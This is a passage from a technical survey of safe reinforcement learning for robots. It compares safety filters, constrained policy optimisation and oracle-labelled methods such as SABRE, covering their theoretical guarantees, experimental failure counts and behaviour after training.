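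$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.047}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.953} \approx 0.099,$$

so the filter accepts every action. Yet the robot fails within 30 steps on 76 per cent of its trips. To limit failures per trip, a designer would need an undiscounted critic.

### Training under a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues prove a much stronger result for a filter that makes no errors. They compare two decision problems. The first, a safety-critical Markov decision process, has a set $F$ of failure states, and the agent maximises its expected return using only policies that avoid $F$ with probability 1. In the second, the filtered Markov decision process, the filter $\phi$ is part of the environment. If the agent proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment carries out the action $\phi(s,a)$ and gives its reward.

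The theorem assumes a perfect filter. In every state of $\Omega^*$, the largest controlled-invariant safe set, such a filter outputs an action that keeps the system in $\Omega^*$, and it leaves a proposed action unchanged if that action already does so. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time.

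Training is safe from the first step, whatever the learning algorithm does, because the first state lies in $\Omega^*$ and each executed action leads to another state in $\Omega^*$.

Learning algorithms that converge in ordinary decision processes also converge under the filter, because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process with bounded rewards. The usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still apply. Tabular Q-learning can realistically meet them, but convergence is generally unproven for large neural networks.

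Finally, the agent loses no return compared with the best safe policy. In each state, the best value under the filter is the maximum over all proposals, and the best safe value is the maximum over safe actions only. The two are equal:

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\} = \max_{b\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

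The filter outputs only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged, so the possible values of its output $\phi(s,a)$ in state $s$ are exactly the safe actions there. The filtered problem and the problem restricted to safe actions therefore have the same Bellman equation. With a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the best returns are the same. (With infinitely many actions, a supremum replaces the maximum.) A policy within 0.1 of the best return under the filter is also within 0.1 of the best safe return, as long as the filter stays on.

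If no failure is allowed at the river, the filter might replace a proposal to cross the bridge with one step of waiting. That proposal is then worth $-1 + 0.99 \times 6 = 4.9$, while the detour is worth 6, which is the best safe return. The choice of replacement changes the 4.9 and can make learning easier or harder, but it doesn't affect the best return the agent can reach.

### When the filter is imperfect

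A filter that is too strict can keep the agent safe but may reduce its return, because it blocks some safe actions. If the filter always leaves an action whose value, with the best safe policy followed afterwards, is within $\eta$ of the best safe action's value, the total loss is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 5, nearly the whole value of the detour, so minor restrictions at every step can greatly reduce return.

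A false acceptance does more damage, because safety depends on every action keeping the system in $\Omega^*$. Oh and colleagues prove that outside this set, no policy can guarantee avoiding failure. If the filter wrongly accepts the icy bridge, crossing it earns the best return in the filtered process, 10, so a convergent algorithm learns to cross on every trip.

The convergence proofs apply only if the filter does not change over time, so they do not cover a filter that keeps learning alongside the policy. Oh and colleagues recommend finishing the filter's training first, then training the task policy with the filter switched on.

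Few designers can compute $\Omega^*$ exactly. According to Oh and colleagues, dynamic programming does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables, and their simulated car supplies 40 or 72 measurements, depending on the task. They therefore trained a safety critic and a fallback policy and tested two filters. One relied on the critic's score and did not prevent every failure. The other simulated each proposed action followed by 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came safely to a near stop.

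If the fallback policy is poorly trained, more simulated checks fail and the filter refuses more safe actions, but it does not accept a dangerous one. If a later proposal fails its check, the car can still follow the fallback policy that the filter has already tested. This guarantee holds regardless of a neural network's accuracy, as long as the simulator matches the real system and a stationary car is safe. The second assumption may fail on a motorway.

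### From one hazard to a whole trip

Conformal calibration allows for an imperfect critic, but its bound applies to a single hazard, and a robot may propose many on one trip. If it proposes 50 and the filter accepts each with probability 0.02, independently of the others, the probability of at least one acceptance is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

If a filter has a 2 per cent chance of accepting each hazardous proposal, the probability that it accepts at least one of 200 is 98 per cent. This assumes that acceptances are independent, which is doubtful because successive proposals on one trip resemble each other. For a trip with 50 hazardous proposals, the probability would be only 2 per cent if the filter accepted either all of them or none, but could reach 100 per cent if it never accepted more than one per trip. Calibration on single hazards does not show which case applies.

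A designer can keep the total risk across 50 hazards below 2 per cent, without assuming independence, by dividing the 2 per cent level by 50. The new level of 0.0004 requires at least 2,499 recorded hazards instead of 49, and the filter will refuse more safe actions. Alternatively, the designer can treat each episode as one calibration example, represented by its lowest-scoring hazard. The bound then covers a whole episode, provided that new episodes are exchangeable with the recorded ones.

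Constraining the policy also helps. If the constraint reduces hazardous proposals from 50 to 5, the probability of accepting at least one falls from 64 to 10 per cent under the same independence assumption. However, the remaining hazards may be the hardest for the critic to recognise, so the designer has to recalibrate on the new policy's proposals.

### Starting without safety knowledge

None of these methods can prevent every failure if the agent starts with no information about danger. For example, two towns might look identical to a robot's sensors, but the left street ends in the river in one town and the right street does in the other. If the robot turns left with probability $p$ on its first trip and right otherwise, it fails with probability $p$ in the first town and $1-p$ in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 0.5 or more. A better learning algorithm cannot help, because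 the failure indicator stays at 0 until the robot has made its choice. Bharadhwaj and colleagues likewise state that an agent with only a failure indicator must fail a few times during training.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proves that agents that receive a yes-or-no damage signal can identify all unsafe actions with probability 1 in a finite expected time, so the number of failures can be finite. This guarantee is enough for a cheap robot that its owner can repair, but not if one failure could kill someone.

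Avoiding even the first failure requires additional information. In continuous control, the immediate history of states and actions may be enough. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) constructs provably safe actions from this history and describes it as the minimum information needed for zero violations.

A mentor can also provide the missing knowledge. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) analyses an agent that plans for bad cases and sometimes lets a mentor act in its place. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably does not cause an event that has never happened before. The rate at which it asks the mentor falls to zero over time. The result holds only if the agent's set of possible world models includes some that can detect the event.

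### Labels from an oracle

A person who labels actions between episodes can prevent failures without watching the robot in real time. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proves this for an algorithm called SABRE. The person serves as an offline safety oracle, answering whether any given action would be safe in a state the agent has already visited. The oracle can therefore identify a dangerous action before the agent tries it, unlike a failure indicator, which provides information only about actions the agent has taken.

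SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules and one policy that the designer knows to be safe, such as standing still. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It discards every candidate rule that contradicts a label.
2. It permits only the known safe policy and policies whose actions are safe under all the remaining rules.
3. Within these policies, it rewards the agent for reaching states where the remaining rules disagree about some action.
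4. After the episodes, it asks the oracle about those disagreements.

To keep the analysis simple, SABRE updates the set of permitted policies only after several rounds of steps 3 and 4. At the end, it optimises the real reward over the permitted policies.

Suppose the delivery robot knows that there is a safe speed limit on the ramp, but not what it is. Labels show that 0.4 metres per second is safe and 1.6 is not. The candidate rules differ on the speeds in between, so the robot drives at 0.4 or less and asks the oracle about those speeds afterwards. If the oracle labels 1.0 as safe, the robot may use every speed up to 1.0 on the next trip, without ever having driven too fast.

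SABRE is guaranteed with certainty never to take an unsafe action, either during training or with the final policy. It takes only actions that every candidate rule classifies as safe, and the true rule is always among the candidates because it agrees with every label. The final policy's return is within $\epsilon$ of the best safe policy's with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is now a chosen chance of error.

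The number of labels grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, apart from smaller factors, so going from an accuracy $\epsilon$ of 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the labels. With a standard algorithm for a finite set of states, the number of episodes grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so the same gain in accuracy takes about 100 times as many episodes. The number of episodes also grows with the eighth power of the episode length, which is $10^{16}$ for episodes of 100 steps.

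Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE five times on a small artificial task with five steps per episode and four actions. It took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and reached a return similar to that of an ordinary algorithm. It required labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it met. The candidate rules were linear functions of features that the task supplied, which made it easy to check whether they all agreed. There is no such check for neural networks that work from camera images.

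SABRE's guarantee holds only if the true safety rule is among its candidates, which Bennett and colleagues describe as a major limitation. Suppose every candidate is a simple speed limit, and the oracle has labelled 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second as safe. SABRE then permits every speed in between. If the robot shakes and tips over at 0.8, none of the candidates was correct and the guarantee doesn't apply. The oracle must also label actions by their later consequences. If someone labels a move on the wet ramp as safe because the robot is still dry, SABRE inherits the mistake.

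### The guarantees compared

| Method | Quantity bounded | Period covered | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods | Expected cost | The policy at convergence | Training converges to a policy within budget |
| CPO (Achiam and colleagues) | Expected discounted cost of an episode | Each policy after an update | Exact cost estimates, and steps far smaller than usual for a useful bound |
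| Conservative critic (Bharadhwaj and colleagues) | Failure probability of an episode | Each policy after an update | Overestimation that outweighs the effect of the policy change |
| SQRL (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Discounted failure probability from each state | All policies in the second phase | A critic that is exact for the current policy, and an acceptable action in every state |
| Perfect filter (Oh and colleagues) | Any failure, with probability 0 | Every step from the start of training | Exact knowledge of which actions stay in $\Omega^*$ |
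| Conformal calibration | Probability of accepting a hazard | One new hazard | Exchangeability with the recorded hazards |
| SABRE (Bennett and colleagues) | Any unsafe action, with certainty | Every step of training and the final policy | A correct oracle, the true rule among the candidates, and a known safe policy |

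## Failures and data used during training: what the experiments show

For robots controlled by neural networks, most of these bounds are too loose to predict how many accidents training will cause, so designers have to rely on experiments. In most published experiments, filters outperform constrained policy optimisation, sometimes by a factor of 100. The size of the advantage depends partly on what the experimenters counted and how much training the filter had before they started counting.

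### Steps, failures and prior data

Training a safe policy takes time steps, involves failures, and may require data or labels collected beforehand. A method can have few failures during training because it uses a lot of prior data.

Suppose a filter for the delivery robot needs 400 recorded failures, after which the robot fails 5 times while it learns a delivery round. A constrained policy with no prior data fails 200 times while it learns the same round. The filter is 40 times better if the operator counts only failures during learning, but about twice as bad if the operator counts all failures, with 405 against 200. If the operator reuses the filter for three different rounds, the total is 415 failures, against 600 for the constrained policy. A designer has to build the filter only once for any number of tasks, as long as the robot's dynamics and the failure states stay the same, an advantage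 that Oh and colleagues stress. The 400 recorded failures take computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot they could mean 400 repairs.

Comparisons of failure counts also depend on whether failures are counted per episode or per step, because most of the experiments below end an episode at the first failure. Suppose an episode lasts at most 500 steps. A careless policy always fails after 50 steps, and a careful one fails in one episode out of ten, after 250 steps on average. In 200 episodes, the careless policy fails 200 times and the careful one 20 times. In 100,000 steps, the careless policy starts 2,000 episodes and fails in all of them, while the careful one starts about 210 and fails in 21. The careless policy therefore fails 10 times as often per episode and 95 times as often per step. Thananjeyan and colleagues count failures by episode and Oh and colleagues count them by step,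 so the ratios from their experiments cannot be compared directly.

Ranking methods by total failures also penalises a constrained method for failures that its budget allows. A robot that exactly meets a budget of 0.02 fails 200 times in 10,000 trips, and the best policy in a CMDP usually uses the whole budget. The ranking in effect tests every method against a ban on failure, which the constrained method was not trained to meet.

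### How many samples a constraint costs in theory

Theorists have largely settled how many samples a CMDP requires when the numbers of states and actions, $|S|$ and $|A|$, are finite and a simulator can return a sample for any of them. In 2022, Sharan Vaswani and colleagues proved bounds for two versions of the problem, both of which ask for a return within $\epsilon$ of the best. If the final policy may exceed the budget slightly, the number of samples grows as

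$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2},$$

which is the same as without a constraint. If the policy has to stay within the budget, the number grows as

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the gap between the budget and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. With $\gamma = 0.99$, strict compliance multiplies the bound by 100 if the gap is 10, and by 25 million if the gap is 0.02, as it is for the icy bridge with its risk-free detour. For a ban on failure, the gap is zero and the bound is infinite. A designer who already has a perfect filter avoids the extra factor, because training under such a filter is an ordinary decision problem, but the samples needed to build the filter come on top. None of these bounds counts failures, since the simulator supplies every sample.

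### One critic, several uses

In 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues ran the most direct of the early comparisons, testing Recovery RL against six other methods on six simulated tasks, with ten training runs per method and task. In three tasks, a point moves around obstacles or through a maze. In a fourth, the agent sees a maze only through camera images. In the other two, a gripper has to lift a red block out of a group without toppling any block, and in one of these a second arm moves in and out of the workspace.

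Every method trained its task policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards varied actions. Four of the six rivals used the same safety critic as Recovery RL, pre-trained on the same recorded failures:

- Lagrangian relaxation adds the critic's score to the policy's objective, with a multiplier that training adjusts.
- An off-policy version of Tessler and colleagues' method subtracts the score, weighted by such a multiplier, from the reward.
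- Risk-sensitive policy optimisation uses a multiplier that falls to zero on a fixed schedule.
- SQRL combines Lagrangian relaxation with a filter that redraws refused actions.

The other two comparison methods did not use the critic. One subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward at each failure, and the other did not account for safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues did not test CPO.

They ranked the methods by a single number,

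$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{failures}+1},$$

with both totals taken over the whole of training. On this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation. The rivals usually completed a similar number of tasks but failed much more often. An exception was the task with the moving arm, where Recovery RL completed fewer tasks than the next best method.

When failures are rare, each one changes the ratio sharply. A method with 99 successes scores 100 if it never fails, 50 if it fails once and 5 if it fails 19 times. A twentyfold advantage can therefore mean 19 fewer failures or several thousand fewer, depending on how often the better method failed. The ratio can also favour inactivity. An agent that never moves scores 1, while one with 10 successes and 20 failures scores 0.52. Thananjeyan and colleagues also plotted successes and failures separately,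 and those curves are a better guide than the ratio for an operator who knows how serious a failure would be.

The critic and the learning algorithm were the same in Recovery RL and Lagrangian relaxation, so neither can explain the gap between the two methods. Filtering alone does not explain Recovery RL's advantage, because SQRL also filtered actions and did worse. Recovery RL differs from SQRL in what it does after rejecting an action, and in leaving risk out of the task policy's objective. Its recovery policy had also trained on the recorded failures. On the block tasks, only the version of Recovery RL that plans ahead clearly beat the other methods.

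The tuning may have helped Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues first chose the critic's discount factor and the risk threshold that suited Recovery RL, then used nearly the same values for the other methods and tuned only their penalty weights. In one navigation task, the discount factor was 0.8 and the threshold 0.3. These values make sense for triggering a recovery policy, because the critic detects an unavoidable collision about five steps ahead. But 0.3 is a lax limit on the policy's average risk, and someone tuning for Lagrangian relaxation first might have chosen a lower one. In defence of the comparison, the other methods were sensitive to the penalty weight on the block task, while Recovery RL kept failures low over a range of thresholds. This is an advantage on a real robot, where trying more settings causes more failures.

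### The failures recorded beforehand

The critics in this comparison started with many examples of failure. To produce these, Thananjeyan and colleagues steered the agent into obstacles in the navigation tasks. In the block tasks, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added noise to its movements when it came close.

| Task | Transitions supplied | Of these, with a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
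| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Block extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Block extraction with moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

In Navigation 1, the agent almost never hit an obstacle while it learned the task, but it had 455 failure transitions to learn from before it started. The published ratios do not count these. The omission does not distort comparisons among methods that share the critic, since all of them received the same data. However, it makes those methods look better relative to the reward penalty and the unconstrained agent, which received none, and it makes the whole approach appear to need fewer failures than it does.

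On the block task without the moving arm, Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 transitions of prior data instead of 20,000, and became much worse only below that. If the smaller set had the same share of failures, it contained about 18 of them. Removing pre-training altogether was far more harmful than this reduction. Stopping all updates to the critic and the recovery policy during task training did less damage than removing pre-training, so on this task most of the useful safety knowledge came from the prior data.

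Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested Recovery RL on a physical surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. Using only camera images, the robot had to move its instrument tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method. This evidence is more limited than the simulation results because the experiment included only three training runs per method and compared Recovery RL with only two alternatives, Lagrangian relaxation and the unconstrained agent.

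The physical failures also had a different cause. In simulated block extraction without the moving arm, the recovery policy was in control at more than 95 per cent of failures. On the physical robot, it was never in control when a failure occurred, because the critic had accepted the actions that led to the collisions. To prevent most of these collisions, the designer would have had to improve the critic or lower the threshold, because a better recovery policy would have prevented few of them.

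### Other results from 2020

Srinivasan and colleagues counted failures only in the second phase of SQRL's training, while the agent learned a harder version of the task it had practised. They compared SQRL with plain SAC, CPO and three methods that plan for bad outcomes in other ways, and gave every method the same two phases of training.

In the navigation task with lava pits, SQRL fell in about 1 per cent of cases. With SQRL, the four-legged robot fell about 5 per cent of the time while it learned to run faster than it had practised. With plain SAC, it fell about three times as often. In the last task, a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but SAC turned it better. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute SQRL's lower performance to excessive caution.

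On the four-legged robot, SQRL learned faster and more steadily than SAC. SAC kept trying new behaviour that sometimes made the robot fall, and each fall ended the episode and cut off further reward. When failure ends an episode, a filter that prevents failures also gives the agent longer episodes to learn from. This advantage would shrink in a task where the agent could continue after a failure, such as scraping a kerb while driving.

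The failure rates exclude the pre-training phase, in which the agent had to visit unsafe states so that the critic could learn to recognise them. The rates are therefore relevant to an operator who pre-trains in a simulator and is concerned about failures on the real machine, but they understate the failures for an operator who has no simulator and must run both phases on hardware.

The conservative critic had no recorded failures to learn from at the start of its main experiments, which made its start harder. These experiments covered five simulated tasks, with four training runs each. A point and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block either without toppling it or without leaving a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to learn to walk from a policy that could only stand. The conservative critic had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar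 or better reward. CPO also brought its failure rate close to zero, but took longer. The conservative critic still had failures early in training, even with a failure limit of zero. Its failure rate typically fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps.

The conservative critic and CPO both update the policy within a trust region, so differences between learning algorithms affect this comparison less than most others. However, the first method both filters actions and constrains the policy, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The gain could also come partly or wholly from the method's deliberate overestimation of risk. In a further test on the car task, every method received 1,000 transitions labelled safe or unsafe before training. All methods then failed less often, and the conservative critic improved the most.

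### Safety Gymnasium with a ready-made filter

Oh and colleagues published a more recent comparison in October 2025, using Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, a car drives to a target among four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square of walls. Touching a pillar or crossing a wall counts as a failure. They trained SAC with each of the two filters described earlier, one that relies on the critic's score and one that simulates the fallback policy. They also trained CPO and a version of SAC with no filter, in which each failure ended the episode. Each method had five training runs.

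The car never failed in either task with the simulating filter. It sometimes failed with the score-based filter, but less often than with CPO or unfiltered SAC. CPO had the most failures in the Goal task, and unfiltered SAC had the most in the Circle task.

The filters did not reduce the final return. In the Goal task, both filtered policies reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC. In the Circle task, the simulating filter led to a higher return than any other method, and the policy also learned faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helps in the Circle task because high speed earns reward but also drives the car into the walls, so unfiltered exploration wastes many episodes on crashes. They suggest that the filter has less to prevent in the Goal task because a direct route to the target often avoids the obstacles anyway.

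Before comparing the methods, Oh and colleagues trained the filters' fallback policy and safety critic for 2 million steps in the simulator. The comparison itself ran for 100,000 steps in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task, so the earlier training took 20 times as many steps as the first and about 13 times as many as the second. The failure counts exclude that training. The simulating filter also simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback policy before every action, which can add another 10 million simulated steps to a run of 100,000. None of this matters to a designer with a fast, accurate simulator, but one who has only the physical robot cannot use the simulating filter.

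The comparison between SAC with and without a filter is sound because only the filter differs. The comparison with CPO is weaker. CPO is on-policy and SAC is off-policy, so CPO would learn more slowly even in a task without hazards. Its networks were also smaller, with 64 neurons per layer instead of 256. When Oh and colleagues trained CPO until it converged, it matched the other methods' return in the Goal task. In the Circle task, it matched unfiltered SAC and the score-based filter but stayed below the simulating filter. Most of CPO's deficit in return at 100,000 steps therefore reflects slow learning and is weak evidence of how good a constrained policy can become. The experiment did not include a version of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, which would have been a more informative comparison.

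The score-based filter also had the advantage of a threshold tuned for each task. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest failures, 0.4 in the Goal task and 0.1 in the Circle task. A designer who must avoid failures during this search will probably get somewhat worse results.

### Learning the filter inside a model

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, from April 2026, removes the need for a ready-made simulator. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a model of the environment from data and trains the filter inside that model, where failures do no damage. The danger is that the model may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Dyna-SAuR therefore trains seven networks to predict the next state and treats strong disagreement among them as a hazard, just like a failure. Each round has four steps:

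1. Train the seven networks on all the data collected so far.
2. Train the filter in simulated episodes, which end with a penalty if the agent fails or enters a region where the model is uncertain.
3. Train the task policy through the filter, using simulated data and 40,000 steps in the real environment.
4. Add the real steps to the data, so that the region in which the model is reliable grows and the next filter can be less strict.

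In each state, the filter's network outputs a single vector $u$, with a length between 0 and 1, rather than a score for each action. This vector defines a boundary that divides the possible actions in two. The filter accepts the actions on one side and replaces any other proposed action with the nearest accepted one. With a single motor whose force $a$ lies between −1 and 1, $u = 0.5$ allows only $a \ge 0$, $u = 0.9$ allows only $a \ge 0.8$, and a value close to zero allows almost every action. A longer $u$ makes the filter stricter, so training subtracts a multiple of its length from the filter's objective to discourage unnecessary refusals. In an ablation on the cart task described below, removing this term left the filter safe but lowered the task return.

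The tests used two simulated tasks with ten training runs each. In one, a cart must balance a pole while travelling to a goal near the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged walker must move forward without falling, leaning too far or jumping too high. The jump limit requires foresight because the walker cannot stop itself from rising too far once it is in the air. The three comparison methods were PPO-Lagrangian, a filter method called DH-RL that learns from direct interaction, and Infoprop-Dyna, which learns a similar model but has no safety mechanism.

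Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of them. On the cart task, it failed at most once per run. It had the highest return of the three safe methods on the cart task and about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker.

The comparison with Infoprop-Dyna is the most useful for judging the filter, because both methods learn from a model and started with the same data. Infoprop-Dyna earned more reward on both tasks, so the filter reduced reward here, unlike in the experiments of Oh and colleagues. Their theory predicts this when a filter is too strict, and Dyna-SAuR's filter is strict by design because it also refuses safe actions whose outcome the model cannot predict. On the walker, the reliable region grew slowly, and the return stopped improving after the early rounds.

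DH-RL is also a filter method, and it used the warm-up period to train its filter, but it still failed at least 100 times as often as Dyna-SAuR. This gap was as large as the one between Dyna-SAuR and a constrained method. In the ablation, Dyna-SAuR could not learn a reliable filter when its network described the boundary the way DH-RL does, with one more unbounded number than necessary.

Dyna-SAuR's low failure count excludes failures during its initial data collection. This phase took 30,000 interactions for the cart and 4 million for the walker, as many as in 100 of the method's training rounds. Simple controllers with random actions mixed in collected the data without any safety constraint. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL received the same number of interactions as a warm-up before counting began, so the uncounted phase does not explain their higher counts. Because Dyna-SAuR needs this unprotected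 phase, it does not yet learn safely from scratch. It is more attractive where logs already exist, for instance from years of operation under an older controller, since any policy can supply the initial data.

The extra computation was modest in comparison. A full run on the walker took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 26 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the cart, it took 8 hours, compared with 3 for PPO-Lagrangian.

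### Testing both uses on the same system

None of these experiments compares a filter with a constraint using the same learning algorithm, critic and prior data, and separately tuned limits. Thananjeyan and colleagues come closest, and a designer with a simulator can run the full comparison. The designer can use one off-policy algorithm to train four versions of the agent: with the filter, with a Lagrange multiplier, with both and with neither. If all four start from the same recorded failures, differences in the results come from how each version uses the critic. The designer should tune the filter's threshold and the constraint's budget independently, because a good value for one may be poor for the other.

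The total should include failures during tuning. Suppose a designer tries five thresholds with five training runs each, and each run has 20 failures. The search causes 500 failures, but a report on the best threshold alone would show 100. On hardware, counting all the failures favours methods that work over a wide range of settings, even if another method does better at its best setting.

A count of zero failures is also hard to interpret without the number of trips. A robot with a constant failure rate of 0.02 per trip has a probability of $0.98^{149} \approx 0.049$ of completing 149 independent trips without a failure. It therefore takes about 150 trips without failure to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.02, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.001. The policy keeps changing during training, so a long run without failures early on does not establish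 the failure rate of the final policy.

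## Behaviour after training: with the filter on, with it off, and in changed conditions

Failure counts from training describe an agent that is still learning. After training, the operator runs a fixed policy. The critic may run alongside it, depending on whether the designer used the critic to filter actions or to constrain policy optimisation.

A constrained policy runs without a filter, so it needs no extra computation, but its safety budget holds only on average and only under its training conditions. A filter takes computing time and can stop the robot from finishing its task, but it lets the operator change the safety limit after training.

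### The cost of running a filter

Filters usually run fast enough for real-time control. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, ran several camera-based filters on a robot arm that needs a new command every 67 milliseconds. Three of them took 17 to 18 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics card. A fourth, which searches for the worst plausible prediction, took 40 milliseconds.

A filter's computing time can grow quickly if it has to check many conditions. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) built a filter for a four-legged robot that tests whether the robot could still brake without hitting anything. Checking 2,400 future clearances at each step took 31 milliseconds when each was a separate constraint, and 2.5 milliseconds when they were merged into one smooth minimum. Filtering is harder for teams of robots because every pair can collide. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free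 Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), a joint filter needed every robot's position and proposed action, and took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 for twenty. Each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds whatever the size of the team.

A filter can also trap a robot at the edge of the accepted region. Suppose the delivery robot approaches a narrow gap and the critic's score reaches 0.021, just over the threshold of 0.02. The recovery policy backs away, the score falls to 0.019, and the task policy takes over and drives at the gap again. Setting a second, lower threshold for handing back control, such as 0.01, makes the robot switch less often, but it still makes no progress if the task policy has no other plan. If the critic scores every useful action above the threshold, the robot stops altogether, as often happened with two of the three filters that Mootz and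 colleagues calibrated.

### Taking the filter away

An operator could avoid these drawbacks by removing the filter after training, if the policy has learned to be safe without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test of this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* ("run time assurance" is an engineering term for safety filtering). They trained 880 agents with hand-built filters to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested them with the filter on and off. The table gives success rates for PPO with a filter that switches to a backup controller when necessary.

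| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum's reward already favours staying upright, which may be why its filter made no difference. In docking, the filter enforced a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft approached, and some policies never learned to slow down by themselves. Whether an agent depended on the filter could vary with the random seed alone. Dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, and penalising interventions made it less likely. Agents trained with a penalty for each violation instead of a filter were consistently among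 the best when tested without a filter.

Gadipudi and colleagues showed in November 2026 that SAC can also become dependent on the filter. In their hardest training scene, three simulated robots cross a space with four obstacles. After training with a filter, SAC's policy collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes when they removed the filter. Part of the cause is action aliasing, which can lead the reward critic to overvalue unsafe proposals. Implicit Q-learning, which learns only from executed actions, reduced the collision rate to 8.0 per cent. But the filter had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the data contained few examples of how to escape from one.

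To fill this gap, Gadipudi and colleagues generate artificial near-collision states, so no robot has to enter them. They compute what the filter would do in each state and train the policy to do the same. Policies trained this way had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter, across six settings in which each robot sensed only its surroundings. The protection was weaker in conditions further from those used in training. When sixteen robots used a policy trained with three, 7 per cent of episodes had a collision, compared with 100 per cent for a policy that had not been trained to copy the filter.

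They also prove that small copying errors do not build up. Let $h$ be the distance in metres between a robot and the edge of its safety margin. Like the shield of Ju and colleagues, the filter limits how fast a robot may approach: $h$ may shrink by at most $\alpha h$ per second. If the unfiltered policy exceeds this closing speed by at most $\nu$, then for time steps of length $\Delta t$

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,h_t - \Delta t\,\nu, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad h_t \ge -\frac{\nu}{\alpha}$$

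at every step, if the robot starts outside the margin. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and $\nu = 0.1$ metres per second, it enters the margin by at most 5 centimetres, however long it runs. This proof covers robots that can change velocity instantly. For robots with momentum, the bound can use up most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on the tests. Copying also reproduces the filter's mistakes. Theirs used known positions, whereas a learned critic would pass on its false acceptances.

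Cinun and Hu found less dependence on the filter when they trained SAC with it as part of the policy. On the training maps, removing the filter lowered their four-legged robot's success rate from 99.7 to 95.1 per cent, but raised its failure rate about sixteenfold, from 0.3 to 4.9 per cent. Removing a simpler filter, which ignored the braking distance, raised the failure rate from 8.0 to 20.7 per cent. An operator considering removing a filter should therefore compare failure rates, preferably in a simulator.

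The theory gives no reason to expect a policy trained with a filter to be safe without it. The optimality proof by Oh and colleagues assumes that the same filter stays on after training and relies on it entirely for safety. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

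### Changing the limit later

A change to a filter's threshold takes effect at the next time step. Whether the critic's scores remain valid depends on the critic's type, as the comparison between SQRL and reachability critics showed. The task policy, however, does not adapt to the new threshold. If the delivery robot trained with a threshold of 0.05, it learned to cross the icy bridge. When the operator lowers the threshold to 0.02, the robot keeps proposing the bridge and may wait on the bank indefinitely. If it trained with 0.02, it learned to take the detour, and it keeps doing so after the operator raises the threshold to 0.05, even though the filter would now allow the bridge.

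The limit can also vary while the robot runs. According to *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), a strict filter overrides a competent policy early and often, while a lenient one lets an unreliable policy reach the safety boundary, where the filter intervenes abruptly. The paper proposes making the filter stricter when a monitor assigns lower confidence to the policy on the current input.

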